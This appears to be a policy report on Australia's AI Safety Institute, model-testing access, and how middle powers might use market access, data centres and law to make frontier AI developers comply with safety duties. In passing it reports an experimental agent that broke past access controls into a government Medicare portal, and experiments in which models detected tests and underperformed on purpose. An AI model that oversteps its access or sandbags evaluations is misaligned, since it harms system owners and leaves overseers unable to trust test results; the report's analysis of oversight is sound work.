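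The institute's remit is still very wide. The blog hey.paris quotes job advertisements covering weapons, cyber attack, loss of control, influence over public information and "broader systemic risks". According to the ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, Conroy also plans to work on harms already affecting Australians, particularly marginalised groups. When the government announced the institute, the risk researcher Alexander Saeri told Information Age that it needed a mission centred on frontier risks. That would be better than a wide remit, because other Australian regulators already deal with unfair lending software and unsafe medical devices, but none of them tests frontier models.

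The institute's first publication appeared in August. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) describes it as a study that the department commissioned from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body. The study covers agents that deal with other organisations' agents, such as a retailer's purchasing agent negotiating with a supplier's sales agent. It distinguishes settings where one organisation governs all the agents, settings where several organisations share governance, and the open internet, where there may be nobody in charge. For each setting, it identifies who could apply a control and where nobody can.

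This is sensible groundwork, but it analyses possible risks and does not test any particular developer's model. By 12 August, the date of GovTech Review's article, OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach. The Australian institute did not hear about it until more than five weeks after that date.

The institute later took part in the rapid review of the breach, as Bot Mutiny notes, and it is expected to carry out the independent evaluations for the planned regulator. The cost will depend on how many models it has to test. If there were ten important releases a year and each took four specialists two months, the testing would take 80 person-months, or nearly seven people working full time. At A$300,000 each a year, including overheads, they would cost about A$2 million. That is a little over a quarter of the institute's average yearly budget, so it could afford a modest testing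 programme. Finding seven such specialists, and keeping any in reserve for the next incident, would be much harder.

### What a tester can conclude from each kind of access

A tester with an ordinary subscription has the same access as the public and doesn't need anyone's permission to check whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice or an agent ignores instructions. This access is a poor way to measure what a malicious user could do with a model, because a model that refuses a task can look like one that can't do it.

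Suppose a tester asks a model 100 times to break into a practice server, and it succeeds three times. The model may be bad at hacking, or it may be very good at hacking but usually refuse. If the developer supplies a version with its safeguards switched off, and it succeeds 60 times out of 100, the tester knows that the safeguards stopped 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anyone who got round the safeguards or stole the weights would have the model that succeeds 60 times. British and American government testers used versions without safeguards for this reason when they ran the simulated company network in July.

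With early access, a tester can run the same tests before the public gets the model, while the developer still has time to fix a fault, add a safeguard or delay the release. hey.paris asks whether testing a model after its worldwide release is "less prevention than documentation". That is a little harsh, since a hospital or ministry can still decide not to buy the model, but an attacker in another country can use it from the first day. Developers often keep adjusting a model until release, so a tester with early access needs to repeat the important tests on the finished version.

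The deepest access is to the developer's internal records, such as its own test results, descriptions of the training data, and logs of what experimental agents did. Outside testing would not have revealed the Medicare breach, which OpenAI itself found only by searching its past records.

Records also matter because a model may behave differently during a test. The ADM+S Centre points to experiments in which models detected that they were being tested and underperformed. A tester cannot rule this out from a poor score alone. With logs from ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test, the tester can compare the model's behaviour in the two settings.

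Developers have a legitimate reason to limit deeper access, because every outside tester who holds a model without safeguards or confidential records is another target for thieves. A report on secure third-party access by the British defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) includes a matrix that relates access to risk. A small institute that wants more access than a subscription provides will have to show that it can protect what it receives. Australia's institute has an advantage because it works with the Australian Signals Directorate, which protects government secrets.

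RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes between access for governments, which claim a right to see a model first; for independent evaluators, who check whether it is safe and secure; and for cyber defenders, who need strong models to find flaws in their own systems. Australia's institute would belong to the first two groups. A developer might willingly brief it on a national security threat but be much less willing to let it assess the company's own safety claims.

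The institute can test open-weight models without anyone's permission and remove the safeguards itself. The UK's AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on cyber tasks and found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An institute without the cooperation of closed-model developers could therefore still learn roughly what the best closed models could do half a year ago, at least on cyber tasks.

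The institute would need computers. Saeri told Information Age that it needed funding for computing as well as for talent. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte of memory, which is more than twelve 80-gigabyte chips can hold. Renting sixteen such chips at US$3 an hour each would cost about US$1,150 a day. A few weeks of that is affordable, but thousands of long agent runs on several large models would soon use up a substantial part of a A$7.5 million budget.

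### What Anthropic promised Australia

On 1 April 2026, Ayres and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed a memorandum of understanding, which the Australian Government (2026) published in full. It covers jobs, energy, start-ups and the public service as well as safety.

The safety section has two short clauses. The first covers "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies including the AI Safety Institute, to promote a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. Its verb comes from an earlier line, in which the parties "intend to cooperate and align efforts". In the second, Anthropic "will also explore opportunities" to expand in Australia and work with its researchers, including on safety.

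Neither clause gives the institute a model to test. The memorandum doesn't mention early access, versions with fewer safeguards, internal records or incidents, and it sets no deadline for any exchange. If the agent that entered the Medicare portal had been Anthropic's, the company could have kept quiet about it without going against anything it had signed.

The firmest wording in the document is that Anthropic "will align" its Australian operations with the government's published expectations for data centres, but there is no penalty if it doesn't. In the final section, the parties agree that the memorandum "is not intended to have legal effect" and commits neither of them to future arrangements. It also gives Anthropic no preference in government purchasing, grants or regulatory decisions. This is a useful protection for Australia, because Anthropic hopes to sell AI to the same government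 it is helping to understand AI risk.

Anthropic went further in its own announcement, saying it would share its findings on new capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety and security evaluations. It compared the arrangement to those it has with the American, British and Japanese institutes, and mentioned early access only in describing those. An Australian official could fairly quote the announcement back to the company if the evaluations never happened, but it is a press statement. Australian ministers were more careful. *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic* (Ayres and Charlton, 2026) mentions only the company's "intent" to work with the institute on understanding advanced AI.

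The same announcement included plans for a Sydney office and A$3 million in credits for four Australian research institutions to use Claude. Anthropic therefore got much of what it wanted from the visit whether or not the institute ever tests a model, though this doesn't make the safety cooperation insincere.

Ministers called the memorandum the first arrangement under the National AI Plan. Australia's AI Safety Institute now mentions memorandums with "frontier AI labs" on its website, but does not name the others. The UK has more such relationships and has expanded its collaboration with Google DeepMind through a new research memorandum. A government can hardly rely on these agreements to cover every company, because those that prefer not to cooperate do not sign one.

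The Anthropic text allows the parties to make separate arrangements on particular subjects, so the institute could negotiate a testing agreement that specifies which models it receives, how long before release, and with which safeguards removed. Such a contract could be enforceable, if Anthropic were willing to sign it.

### Borrowing from London and testing with others

Australia signed separate memoranda with the UK and Canada in May 2026. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the British and Australian institutes aim to share information and expertise on capabilities, risks and good testing practice, do research together, and support the international network to which both belong.

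Charlton said the agreements with the UK and Canada gave Australia access to testing methods, expertise and "shared intelligence" on advanced AI. The methods may be the most valuable part for a new institute, because a good cyber test can take a skilled team months to build but very little time to copy. The overview does not mention access to models. If a developer lends British testers an unreleased model on condition that it stays in London, they might pass on a warning, but Australian testers could not check it. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, is already leading a joint project on how people can oversee very capable systems, with help from both institutes, and expected results by the end of the year.

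Australia is a founding member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network has carried out three joint tests, and Australia contributed researchers' expertise before it had an institute.

In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. They tested its general academic knowledge, its command of several languages, and whether it invented facts when it was supposed to stick to a document. None of these tests measured a very dangerous ability. The pilot was mainly meant to find out whether separate institutes could run the same tests and compare the results.

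Singapore led a second, more ambitious exercise in early 2025, with participants from Australia, Canada, South Korea, Japan, Kenya, France, the UK and the EU. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts covering violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards.

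The network reported that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The teams had a language model grade the answers and people check them, and how well the two agreed also varied by language. If the automated grader misunderstands Telugu, the test will make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Literal translation also caused problems, because a request that sounds threatening in one language can sound merely odd in another.

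The third exercise, later in 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cyber attacks. The teams ran open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. They were more interested in how to test agents than in ranking the models, because nobody had settled how much help an agent should get or how to score one that fails for a technical reason before it can do anything harmful.

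These exercises have done more to improve testing than to reveal what frontier models can do. The first two used models that anyone could download, so they didn't need a developer's agreement. Results from public benchmarks are also less reliable because a model may have been trained on the tasks. But Britain and the United States might not have produced the language results alone, and those results matter to the many people who use American models in Korean or Malay.

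### Does a small institute only repeat the work of larger ones?

For the most severe risks, there is a good case that testing by a small country's institute duplicates work done elsewhere. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen can do so in Australia as well as in Britain, and Britain has been testing for such abilities since 2023, with sixteen times Australia's funding. If Australia asks a developer for the same model to run the same test, it takes up the developer's engineers' time and adds another place from which the model could leak.

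Repeating tests still has some value. Test scores depend on details such as the number of attempts a model gets and the software around it, so a second team can catch a mistake. Australia would also be unwise to assume that its allies will always be able to share. The American licence rule imposed on Anthropic's best models in June applied to any foreign person, including an official in Canberra. Finally, the government needs someone who can judge whether a British report applies to Australian hospitals, and people tend to learn how to do that by running tests themselves.

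A stronger reason to have a small institute is that it can run tests that interest few others. Australia's institute could build a copy of the Medicare statistics portal, seal it off from the internet, and give the leading commercial agents the question about skin medicines. If it ran each agent 1,000 times, an agent that tried to get past the access controls once in every 200 runs would make about five attempts. The institute would need only an ordinary subscription, and agencies would learn which agents to worry about and which defences worked. The test would probably understate the danger from a developer's internal experiments, because the Medicare agent lacked the full safeguards of a public product.

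With A$7.5 million a year, Australia would do best to use British methods and results on weapons and general hacking ability, check a few of them, and spend most of its own effort on Australian systems and incidents. Singapore has similarly specialised in languages. South Korea's institute could help the ministry judge the safety results that developers must submit under Article 32, which a ministry without technical staff could not do alone.

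### Voluntary or compulsory access

The UK has relied on developers to give its institute access voluntarily, with fairly good results. In 2024 Politico reported that some developers had not given the institute access before release, although companies had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley Park summit the previous November. Computer Weekly reported that a committee of MPs was concerned about this. By July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had told Parliament that the institute was already receiving recent core frontier models before release from developers including Google DeepMind, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

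Voluntary cooperation has advantages that would be hard to reproduce by law. A willing developer can explain an odd result, suggest a better test or lend an engineer for a week, while one acting under an order might supply only the model. Testing can also be in the company's interest, because the institute may find a flaw before a criminal does. Narayan made this point when he told Computer Weekly that the institute's work on safeguards involves working with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before systems are in wide use.

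In November 2026 the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work as "invaluable" but warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor disclosure of incidents. It was also concerned that the company currently decides when it and the institute disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee listed the lack of statutory powers for access, and of independent checks on companies' safety claims, among the gaps in British law.

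The British government promised in an earlier response to put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It has not done so. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, writes that the institute keeps Britain in touch with developments in the United States and China but is "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. An institute that depends on developers inviting it to test their models has some reason to soften its criticism, though this does not mean that British testers have done so.

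Australia has less to offer developers in exchange for voluntary access than the UK does. The UK institute's testers are good enough that a company may learn something from them, which is probably part of the reason the institute gets models early. An Australian team a few months old cannot yet count on getting access this way. Voluntary access is therefore likely to work less well for Australia than it has for Britain, which makes the planned duty to allow independent evaluation more important.

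A law could set the institute's minimum access and leave the rest to agreement. It might entitle the institute to test a model with reduced safeguards before its release in Australia, and to see the relevant logs after an incident. Memorandums could cover joint research and informal warnings, which depend on trust. The institute would need the means to protect the information it received and a legal duty to do so, or developers would have a legitimate reason to resist.

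Compelling developers to share information would make the most difference for the logs. A developer may be glad to have a government test its new model, but if its agent has just broken into someone's server, it has good reasons to be selective about which logs it shares. When OpenAI offered Services Australia evidence about the Medicare breach, it could decide which of its records Australia would see.

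## Can a middle power use access to its market to make developers comply?

No Australian law gave OpenAI an incentive to share more of its records of the Medicare breach. The government now plans to create such an incentive by setting conditions on doing business in Australia. The law firm Clayton Utz, in *From Principles to Power Points*, saw "a clear signal" of this plan in Albanese's July speech in Sydney.

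Developers earn money from Australian customers, so the government has some power to change their conduct by granting or withholding access to the market. The strength of this leverage depends on how much a developer would lose by leaving.

### The stay-or-leave calculation

A developer that cares only about money will stay in a country and comply with its rules if:

profit expected from the country > added cost of compliance + cost of the precedent

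The added cost excludes what the developer already spends to satisfy other governments. The cost of the precedent is what the developer expects to lose if its compliance leads other governments to demand the same.

With purely illustrative numbers, suppose a developer has revenue of US$50 billion a year, earns 2% of it in Australia, and keeps 40% of that after paying to serve those customers:

$50 billion × 0.02 × 0.40 = $400 million a year

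Suppose an Australian law would require a developer to hire 100 extra staff at $500,000 each, or $50 million a year. Complying might also raise the chance that the rest of the world adopts the same rule by 10 percentage points. Worldwide adoption would cost the developer $1 billion a year, so the precedent adds an expected cost of $100 million a year. The total is $150 million a year, and the developer stays in Australia.

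The 40% has to be a gross margin, which subtracts only the cost of serving customers. OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). That loss doesn't show that OpenAI would gain by leaving Australia, because closing its business there would not save it the cost of training its next model.

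### What the real figures suggest

OpenAI's actual revenue matches the example. Landymore, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, puts it at $50 billion a year at the end of November. Australia's share is less certain. OpenAI has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), so 2% of them would be at least 20 million people, in a country of about 28 million. A 1% share of users is more plausible, though Australia's share of revenue could be higher because Australians are richer than most users and probably more likely to pay. If Australia's share of revenue is 1%, the yearly profit falls to $200 million.

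Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), an annual rate of $68 billion. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated its gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter. Anthropic's *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026) reports that Australia accounted for 1.6% of traffic on Claude.ai, its consumer service, in February, the eleventh-largest share in the world. South Korea had 3.7% in 2025 (Wanyoike, 2026, *Where people use Claude AI the most*).

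In September 2025, Anthropic reported that use was 2.9 times what population would predict in Canada and 4.6 times in Singapore. The table's shares for these two countries are rough estimates, scaled from the Australian figures by population.

| | Share of Claude.ai use | Yearly gross profit if revenue followed use |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 3.7% | US$1.1 billion |
| Canada | about 1.7% | US$510 million |
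| Australia | 1.6% | US$480 million |
| Singapore | about 0.4% | US$120 million |

However, revenue doesn't follow consumer use very closely. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by another investment research firm, subscriptions brought in only 21% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The rest came from customers who pay by usage, such as software companies, and the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue. If Anthropic earned only subscription revenue in Australia, its yearly profit there would be about $100 million.

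The true figure could also be well above $480 million. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that by July Australians were using Claude more than six times as much as expected for their population, the highest rate in the world. In February the multiple was 4.1. If the country's share of traffic rose in proportion, it is now about 2.3%, and the profit would be nearly $700 million.

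A developer deciding whether to leave a country would also consider how much its sales there could grow. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion a year earlier, so a market that is small today may be worth several times as much by the time a law takes effect. OpenAI's revenue barely changed between September and November, and it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would not welcome its departure from a rich country, even one that supplies 1% of its sales.

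Sacra notes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out. A developer that left Australia would therefore lose customers to its rivals within weeks. For the same reason, Australia could do without one developer fairly easily, but not without all of them.

### Cheap duties and expensive ones

Most of the six duties resemble ones the leading developers already have in California or the EU. Sending the Australian government an existing safety framework would take almost no work. Reporting incidents would require a few more staff, some of them working during Australian office hours. Complying would also add little to the precedent that California and the EU have already set.

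Developers may resist a duty more strongly if no other government imposes it. Ministers are considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes as a world first. A developer would have no foreign judgments to consult on what counts as reasonable steps, and other governments would be watching. It would probably stay in Australia anyway, but it would have good reason to spend heavily on lobbying against the offence.

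The most expensive demand would be to delay a model's release worldwide. Suppose Australia told the developer in the example to hold back a new model everywhere for a month while the AI Safety Institute tested it. The developer earns about $1.67 billion in gross profit a month. If it lost a quarter of that to rivals, the delay would cost about $417 million. That is more than it makes from Australia in a year, so it would do better to leave the Australian market.

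The developer would do still better to release the model on time everywhere else and delay it only in Australia. That would cost about $8 million, a quarter of one month's Australian profit, which is a fiftieth as much. Australia can therefore realistically demand tests before a model goes on sale there, but it has little hope of delaying the release elsewhere until the results are in.

A developer can also stay and ignore the law. OpenAI had not registered its Korean representative seven months after the duty began, and the fine for not registering is trivial. Penalties linked to worldwide revenue would be harder to ignore. At the EU's maximum of 3%, the developer in the example could owe $1.5 billion, or nearly four years of its Australian profit. It would comply rather than risk such a fine if compliance were cheap, but the fine would give it a reason to leave if compliance were very expensive.

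### The Brussels effect

Sometimes a company obeys one government's rules everywhere because selling two versions of its product costs more than selling only the version that meets the stricter rules. When the EU required phones to have a common charging port, Apple changed the iPhone worldwide. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. She argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the EU was then the only jurisdiction that could do this alone across many areas of law.

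The theory has five conditions, and *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies a similar set to AI:

- The market must be large enough that companies will not give it up. In an interview for Global Finance's *How the European Union Rules the World*, Bradford pointed to the EU's more than 500 million relatively wealthy consumers, a figure that included Britain. South Korea has about 52 million people, Canada 41 million, Australia 28 million and Singapore 6 million.
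- The government must have the expertise and powers to enforce its rules. South Korea has a law but tiny fines, Australia has yet to create its regulator, and Canada's frontier rules are voluntary.
- The rules must be stricter than everyone else's, or companies will build to another standard. Australia's incident reporting could meet this test if it covered intrusions that California's law leaves out. Singapore has no frontier law at all.
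- The people or businesses that the rules protect must be unable to move away easily. All four countries meet this condition, because a hospital in Brisbane will not relocate to escape a rule on AI.
- Companies must find it impractical or too expensive to run a separate version for each country.

Whether the last condition holds depends on the duty. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so it cannot easily secure the copy that Australians use better than the others. Containment of experimental agents is similarly hard to vary by country. But a developer can notify one government of an incident without notifying another, release a model in one country first, and adjust what a chatbot refuses to discuss according to the user's location.

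A rule that changes how a company trains or protects its models benefits people everywhere, but it also raises the company's costs everywhere, and the profit from a small market may not justify them. Suppose Australia demanded defences against foreign intelligence services that would cost the example developer $1 billion a year. The developer would leave, because its Australian profit is only $400 million. The EU, with perhaps ten times the sales, might get the developer to accept the same demand. Middle powers are therefore least able to impose by themselves the duties most likely to spread through a Brussels effect.

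Australia and other middle powers can still benefit from rules that California and the EU impose. If those rules make OpenAI secure its models better, Australians benefit without their government having to threaten to restrict market access. But middle powers that rely on these rules also have to accept California's and the EU's definitions of an incident.

Governments can also influence each other by example. Australia banned under-16s from social media in 2025, and Canada's Bill C-34 would do the same. Canadian ministers wanted their own ban after seeing another government try one. The platforms had not extended the Australian ban to Canadian teenagers. A small country can set this kind of precedent, but each government that copies it has to pass its own law.

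ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) objects that conditions on market access are coercive and spread rules to people who had no vote on them. That objection is reasonable if Australia tries to control what a company releases in Indonesia, but it has little force against a duty to tell Australia about a break-in to an Australian server.

### How platforms responded to earlier demands

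Australia and Canada have had several disputes with American technology companies that sell mainly advertising. The results fit the stay-or-leave rule fairly well, provided we count a third option, in which a company withdraws only part of its service.

In early 2021 Australia was about to pass its News Media Bargaining Code. The code would let the Treasurer designate a platform, which would then have to bargain with news publishers over payment. If the two sides failed to agree, an arbitrator would choose one side's final offer. Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia. In February, Facebook blocked news there, along with the pages of some health departments and emergency services.

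Facebook ended its news block after about a week, once the government agreed to amendments, including one that required the Treasurer to consider a platform's voluntary deals before designating it. Parliament passed the code, and Google and Facebook signed deals with publishers worth roughly A$200 million a year in total. The Treasurer designated neither company, so neither faced compulsory arbitration.

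But the deals depended on the threat of designation. In March 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, said it would not renew its Australian deals. Designating Meta might have led it to block news again. That December the government instead proposed a charge that large platforms would owe whether or not they carried news, with a discount for those that paid publishers.

In 2023 Canada passed the Online News Act, a law like Australia's. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year in exchange for an exemption from the bargaining rules. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August and was still blocking it two years later, so publishers lost readers and got nothing from Meta. Meta kept its Canadian users and advertisers and gave up only links to news, which it said were a small part of what people saw.

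An AI developer might copy this tactic. If a law covered only "the most technologically advanced models", a company could withhold its newest model and keep selling last year's to Australians. That would hurt its sales more than losing news hurt Meta's, because customers pay for the newest model and could buy one from a rival. Even the EU's size does not prevent partial withdrawals. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new multimodal model, one that handles images as well as text, from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty.

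Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which took effect on 10 December 2025, was harder to avoid in this way. Platforms must take reasonable steps to enforce it or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Several companies objected strongly, but all ten platforms first covered by the law stayed in Australia. By mid-January 2026 they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the government. Reddit complied while challenging the law in the High Court.

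The platforms had good reason to fear the precedent, since other governments were openly considering similar bans. They stayed because leaving would have meant losing their adult users too. The number of closed accounts shows that companies at least partly obeyed, but it doesn't measure how many teenagers opened new ones.

Australia had much less success when it tried to have content removed worldwide. In April 2024 a teenager stabbed a bishop during a church service in Sydney, and video of the attack spread on X. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, ordered X to remove dozens of posts. X blocked them for users in Australia but would not hide them elsewhere. The regulator argued that this was inadequate because Australians could still see the posts with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

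The Federal Court first ordered X to hide the posts worldwide, but in May Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend the order. He did not think worldwide removal was a reasonable step to require under the Australian law, and he was concerned about one country deciding what people in every other country could see. The regulator dropped the case in June. X had complied where that was easy, but because of the judge's refusal, the case never tested whether X would leave Australia rather than hide the posts worldwide.

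A better-drafted law might survive in court. The case for applying a rule overseas is also stronger for model security than for video, because a badly contained agent in California can enter a server in Canberra. Judges would probably accept a worldwide security duty more readily than a worldwide ban on a model's release.

### Pressure from Washington

An American company that dislikes a foreign rule can also ask its own government for help. This makes the rule harder for the other country to maintain, though it doesn't add to the company's cost of compliance.

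In June 2025, US trade pressure led Canada to abandon its digital services tax. The tax would have taken 3% of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, above a threshold, and applied back to 2022. Canada's parliamentary budget officer had estimated that it would raise C$7.2 billion over five years. On 27 June, three days before the first payment was due, President Donald Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax. Canada announced on 29 June that it would drop the tax, and talks resumed.

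The decision is easy to understand, since about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports went to the United States and the tax would have raised less than C$1.5 billion a year. Despite the concession, Trump broke off talks again in October over an Ontario government television advertisement.

South Korea accepted terms on digital regulation as part of a wider trade deal with the United States. In a joint fact sheet published in November 2025, the two governments committed to ensuring that American companies face no discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in digital services. The fact sheet mentions online platform rules, the fees that Korean internet providers want from heavy users of their networks, and cross-border data transfers, but it does not mention the AI Basic Act.

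American officials could nevertheless use the fact sheet against the Act, because in practice the safety duties in Article 32 fall on foreign developers. South Korea could reply that its compute threshold is the same as California's and makes no exception for Korean models. That is a good legal answer, but it is less certain to satisfy Washington, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge American states' own AI laws in court.

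Trade agreements may also limit what an inspector can demand. The agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico, which took effect in 2020, generally prevents a government from requiring access to a company's source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of selling software. It makes an exception for regulators carrying out a specific investigation or examination. Canada could probably rely on that exception to inspect a particular model, but a standing requirement that every developer hand over its code would be harder to defend. Lawyers could also argue for years about whether a model's weights count as source code.

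In August 2025 Trump warned that countries with digital taxes, laws or regulations that hurt American companies could face tariffs and restrictions on American chips. Australia still went ahead with its under-16 social media ban that December. Two cases are too few to prove a pattern, but it would make sense for Washington to fight harder over a tax that takes money from American companies than over a child safety rule that many American parents would like. Frontier safety duties are more like the child safety rule than the tax, as long as the fines do not look like a source of revenue.

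Australia can also point to the Medicare breach when it asks for prompt notice of incidents. The American government would find it awkward to call that request protectionism.

### How to block a model, and how to get round the block

While a company can threaten to leave the market, the government can threaten to block it if it stays without complying. Australia has not announced a power to block companies this way over frontier models, though Parliament could add one to the planned law.

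A developer that cooperates can easily block Australian users by refusing connections from Australian internet addresses and no longer accepting Australian payment cards. If the developer won't cooperate, the government can go to companies that do more business in the country. Apple and Google can remove an app from their Australian stores, banks can decline payments, and internet providers can block a website. The government would also have to cover resellers, since businesses can buy Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic.

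Two privacy regulators have put similar pressure on chatbot developers. In March 2023 Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. In February 2025 South Korea's regulator had new downloads of the DeepSeek app suspended over its handling of personal data. People who already had the app could still use it, and the website remained available. DeepSeek changed its privacy terms, and downloads resumed in late April.

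The rule would predict both outcomes. The regulators asked for fairly easy changes, and the companies made them to get their users back. DeepSeek did so even though the Korean block had obvious gaps.

Blocking a developer's service can still give a country leverage even if some customers evade the block. In the X case, the court heard that about a quarter of Australians used VPNs. If a quarter of the example developer's Australian customers evaded a block and kept paying, it would still lose $300 million of its $400 million in Australian revenue. The loss would probably be larger, because the best customers are businesses, and a bank will not tell its employees to break the law by using a VPN.

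The same block would be much weaker protection against a dangerous model. A criminal planning a cyber attack would willingly use a VPN, and could buy access through an overseas intermediary. Even developers cannot keep out everyone they want to. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers breaking its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. That estimate includes all kinds of violations, most of which may be unrelated to location.

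A block on sales would not have kept out the Medicare agent, because OpenAI ran it internally. If OpenAI left Australia, its experimental agents could still reach Australian websites, and the government would lose its main threat against the company.

The government would also have to explain the block to voters. Australian users would lose the whole service, while OpenAI would lose perhaps 1% or 2% of its revenue. Heavy use makes Australia worth keeping as a market, but it also makes a block more painful at home. The threat is most believable against a single company whose rivals have complied, because schools and businesses can switch to them. If every leading developer refused the same duty, ministers would probably change it.

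Open-weight models are harder to block. Sacra gives the example of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. American hosting firms such as Fireworks run it on their own computers and sell access, so an order to Moonshot would not stop an Australian firm from using it. Open-weight models may also be sold under other names. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier Kimi model, and an Australian customer might not know that.

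Australia could ban local data centres and businesses from running a particular open model. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need about 35 data-centre chips. Few people could run it at home, so inspectors would have a manageable number of places to check. A smaller model can run on a laptop, so inspectors could not find every copy.

The stay-or-leave rule suggests that Australia has little leverage over such developers. Moonshot sells subscriptions and paid access, so it might value its Australian customers a little. A laboratory that gives its weights away and sells nothing in Australia has no profit there to lose, so any compliance cost would be more than it earns by staying.

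## What do developers need from middle powers besides customers?

A developer with no Australian customers may still want Australian land and electricity. Middle powers also supply memory chips, metals, copyrighted works, government contracts and skilled staff. A government could in principle attach safety conditions to any of these. Whether the conditions would work depends on how scarce the input is, who controls it, and how quickly the developer could get it elsewhere.

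### Sites and power

Albanese said in July that Australia "can set the terms" for AI's expansion. According to Information Age, he was referring to its land, energy, minerals, graduates and stable legal system. Amazon has promised A$20 billion for Australian data centres between 2025 and 2029, and in December 2025 OpenAI and the data centre company NextDC announced plans for a A$7 billion site in western Sydney. But Amazon's promise comes to about US$2.9 billion a year, roughly 1.4% of the around US$200 billion the company planned to spend worldwide in 2026.

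Investment can also move to another country. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much of its electricity. By the time it began approving a few again, companies were building on a large scale just across the border in Johor, Malaysia.

Early access to power is worth more to a developer than cheap power. Suppose a one-gigawatt site, which would use about as much electricity as 1.5 million Australian homes, holds US$30 billion of chips that last five years. The chips lose $6 billion of their value a year, or $500 million a month. Electricity that costs $10 less per megawatt-hour would save:

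1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × $10 ≈ $88 million a year

If the chips sit idle for a month because the grid connection isn't ready, the developer loses nearly six times what the cheaper power saves in a year. A government that can offer an early connection therefore has something to bargain with. A safety condition that cost the developer $50 million a year would cost it far less than one month's delay.

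So far the Australian government has mostly asked for things other than AI safety. In March 2026 it published voluntary expectations for data centres, and in July Albanese promised stronger, binding rules. According to the law firm Gadens (2026), large data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of their grid connection, and put at least as much power into the grid as they take out. They would also have to limit their water use, pay for any extra water infrastructure, and stay out of places where they would compete with new housing. These rules would protect neighbours and electricity customers, but they would not stop a company from training a dangerous model.

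The federal government shares the power to approve the sites with the states and territories. The law firm Corrs notes that the Northern Territory has already called federal plans to prevent new gas-fired power stations an "overreach". A state that wanted the construction jobs might object to a safety condition too.

### The case for hosting training

Almost all of Australia's data centre infrastructure hosts foreign-owned capacity for running AI models, according to the Perth USAsia Centre, a foreign policy think tank. The government would like developers to train frontier models there too. Officials told a parliamentary hearing on 18 September that this would give Australia "access and influence", as Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) reports.

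Abigail Bradshaw, who heads the Australian Signals Directorate, told the hearing that her agency was learning about misbehaving agents "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations". Services Australia had reported the Medicare flaw to the agency's cyber security centre three days before the hearing, though the public didn't know that yet. Bradshaw suggested that the government could force AI companies to let it test their newest models early and propose safety improvements.

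The joint select committee addressed early access in its October letter. Its final report in November recommended imposing conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia and reserving computing capacity for domestic use, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

Reserving even a tiny share of a site's chips would help the AI Safety Institute. If a site with 300,000 chips set aside 0.1% of them, the institute would get 300. Renting that many around the clock at US$3 an hour each would cost about US$7.9 million a year, more than the institute's average annual budget. The institute could run open-weight models on the chips, as could agencies that had lost access to American developers' models.

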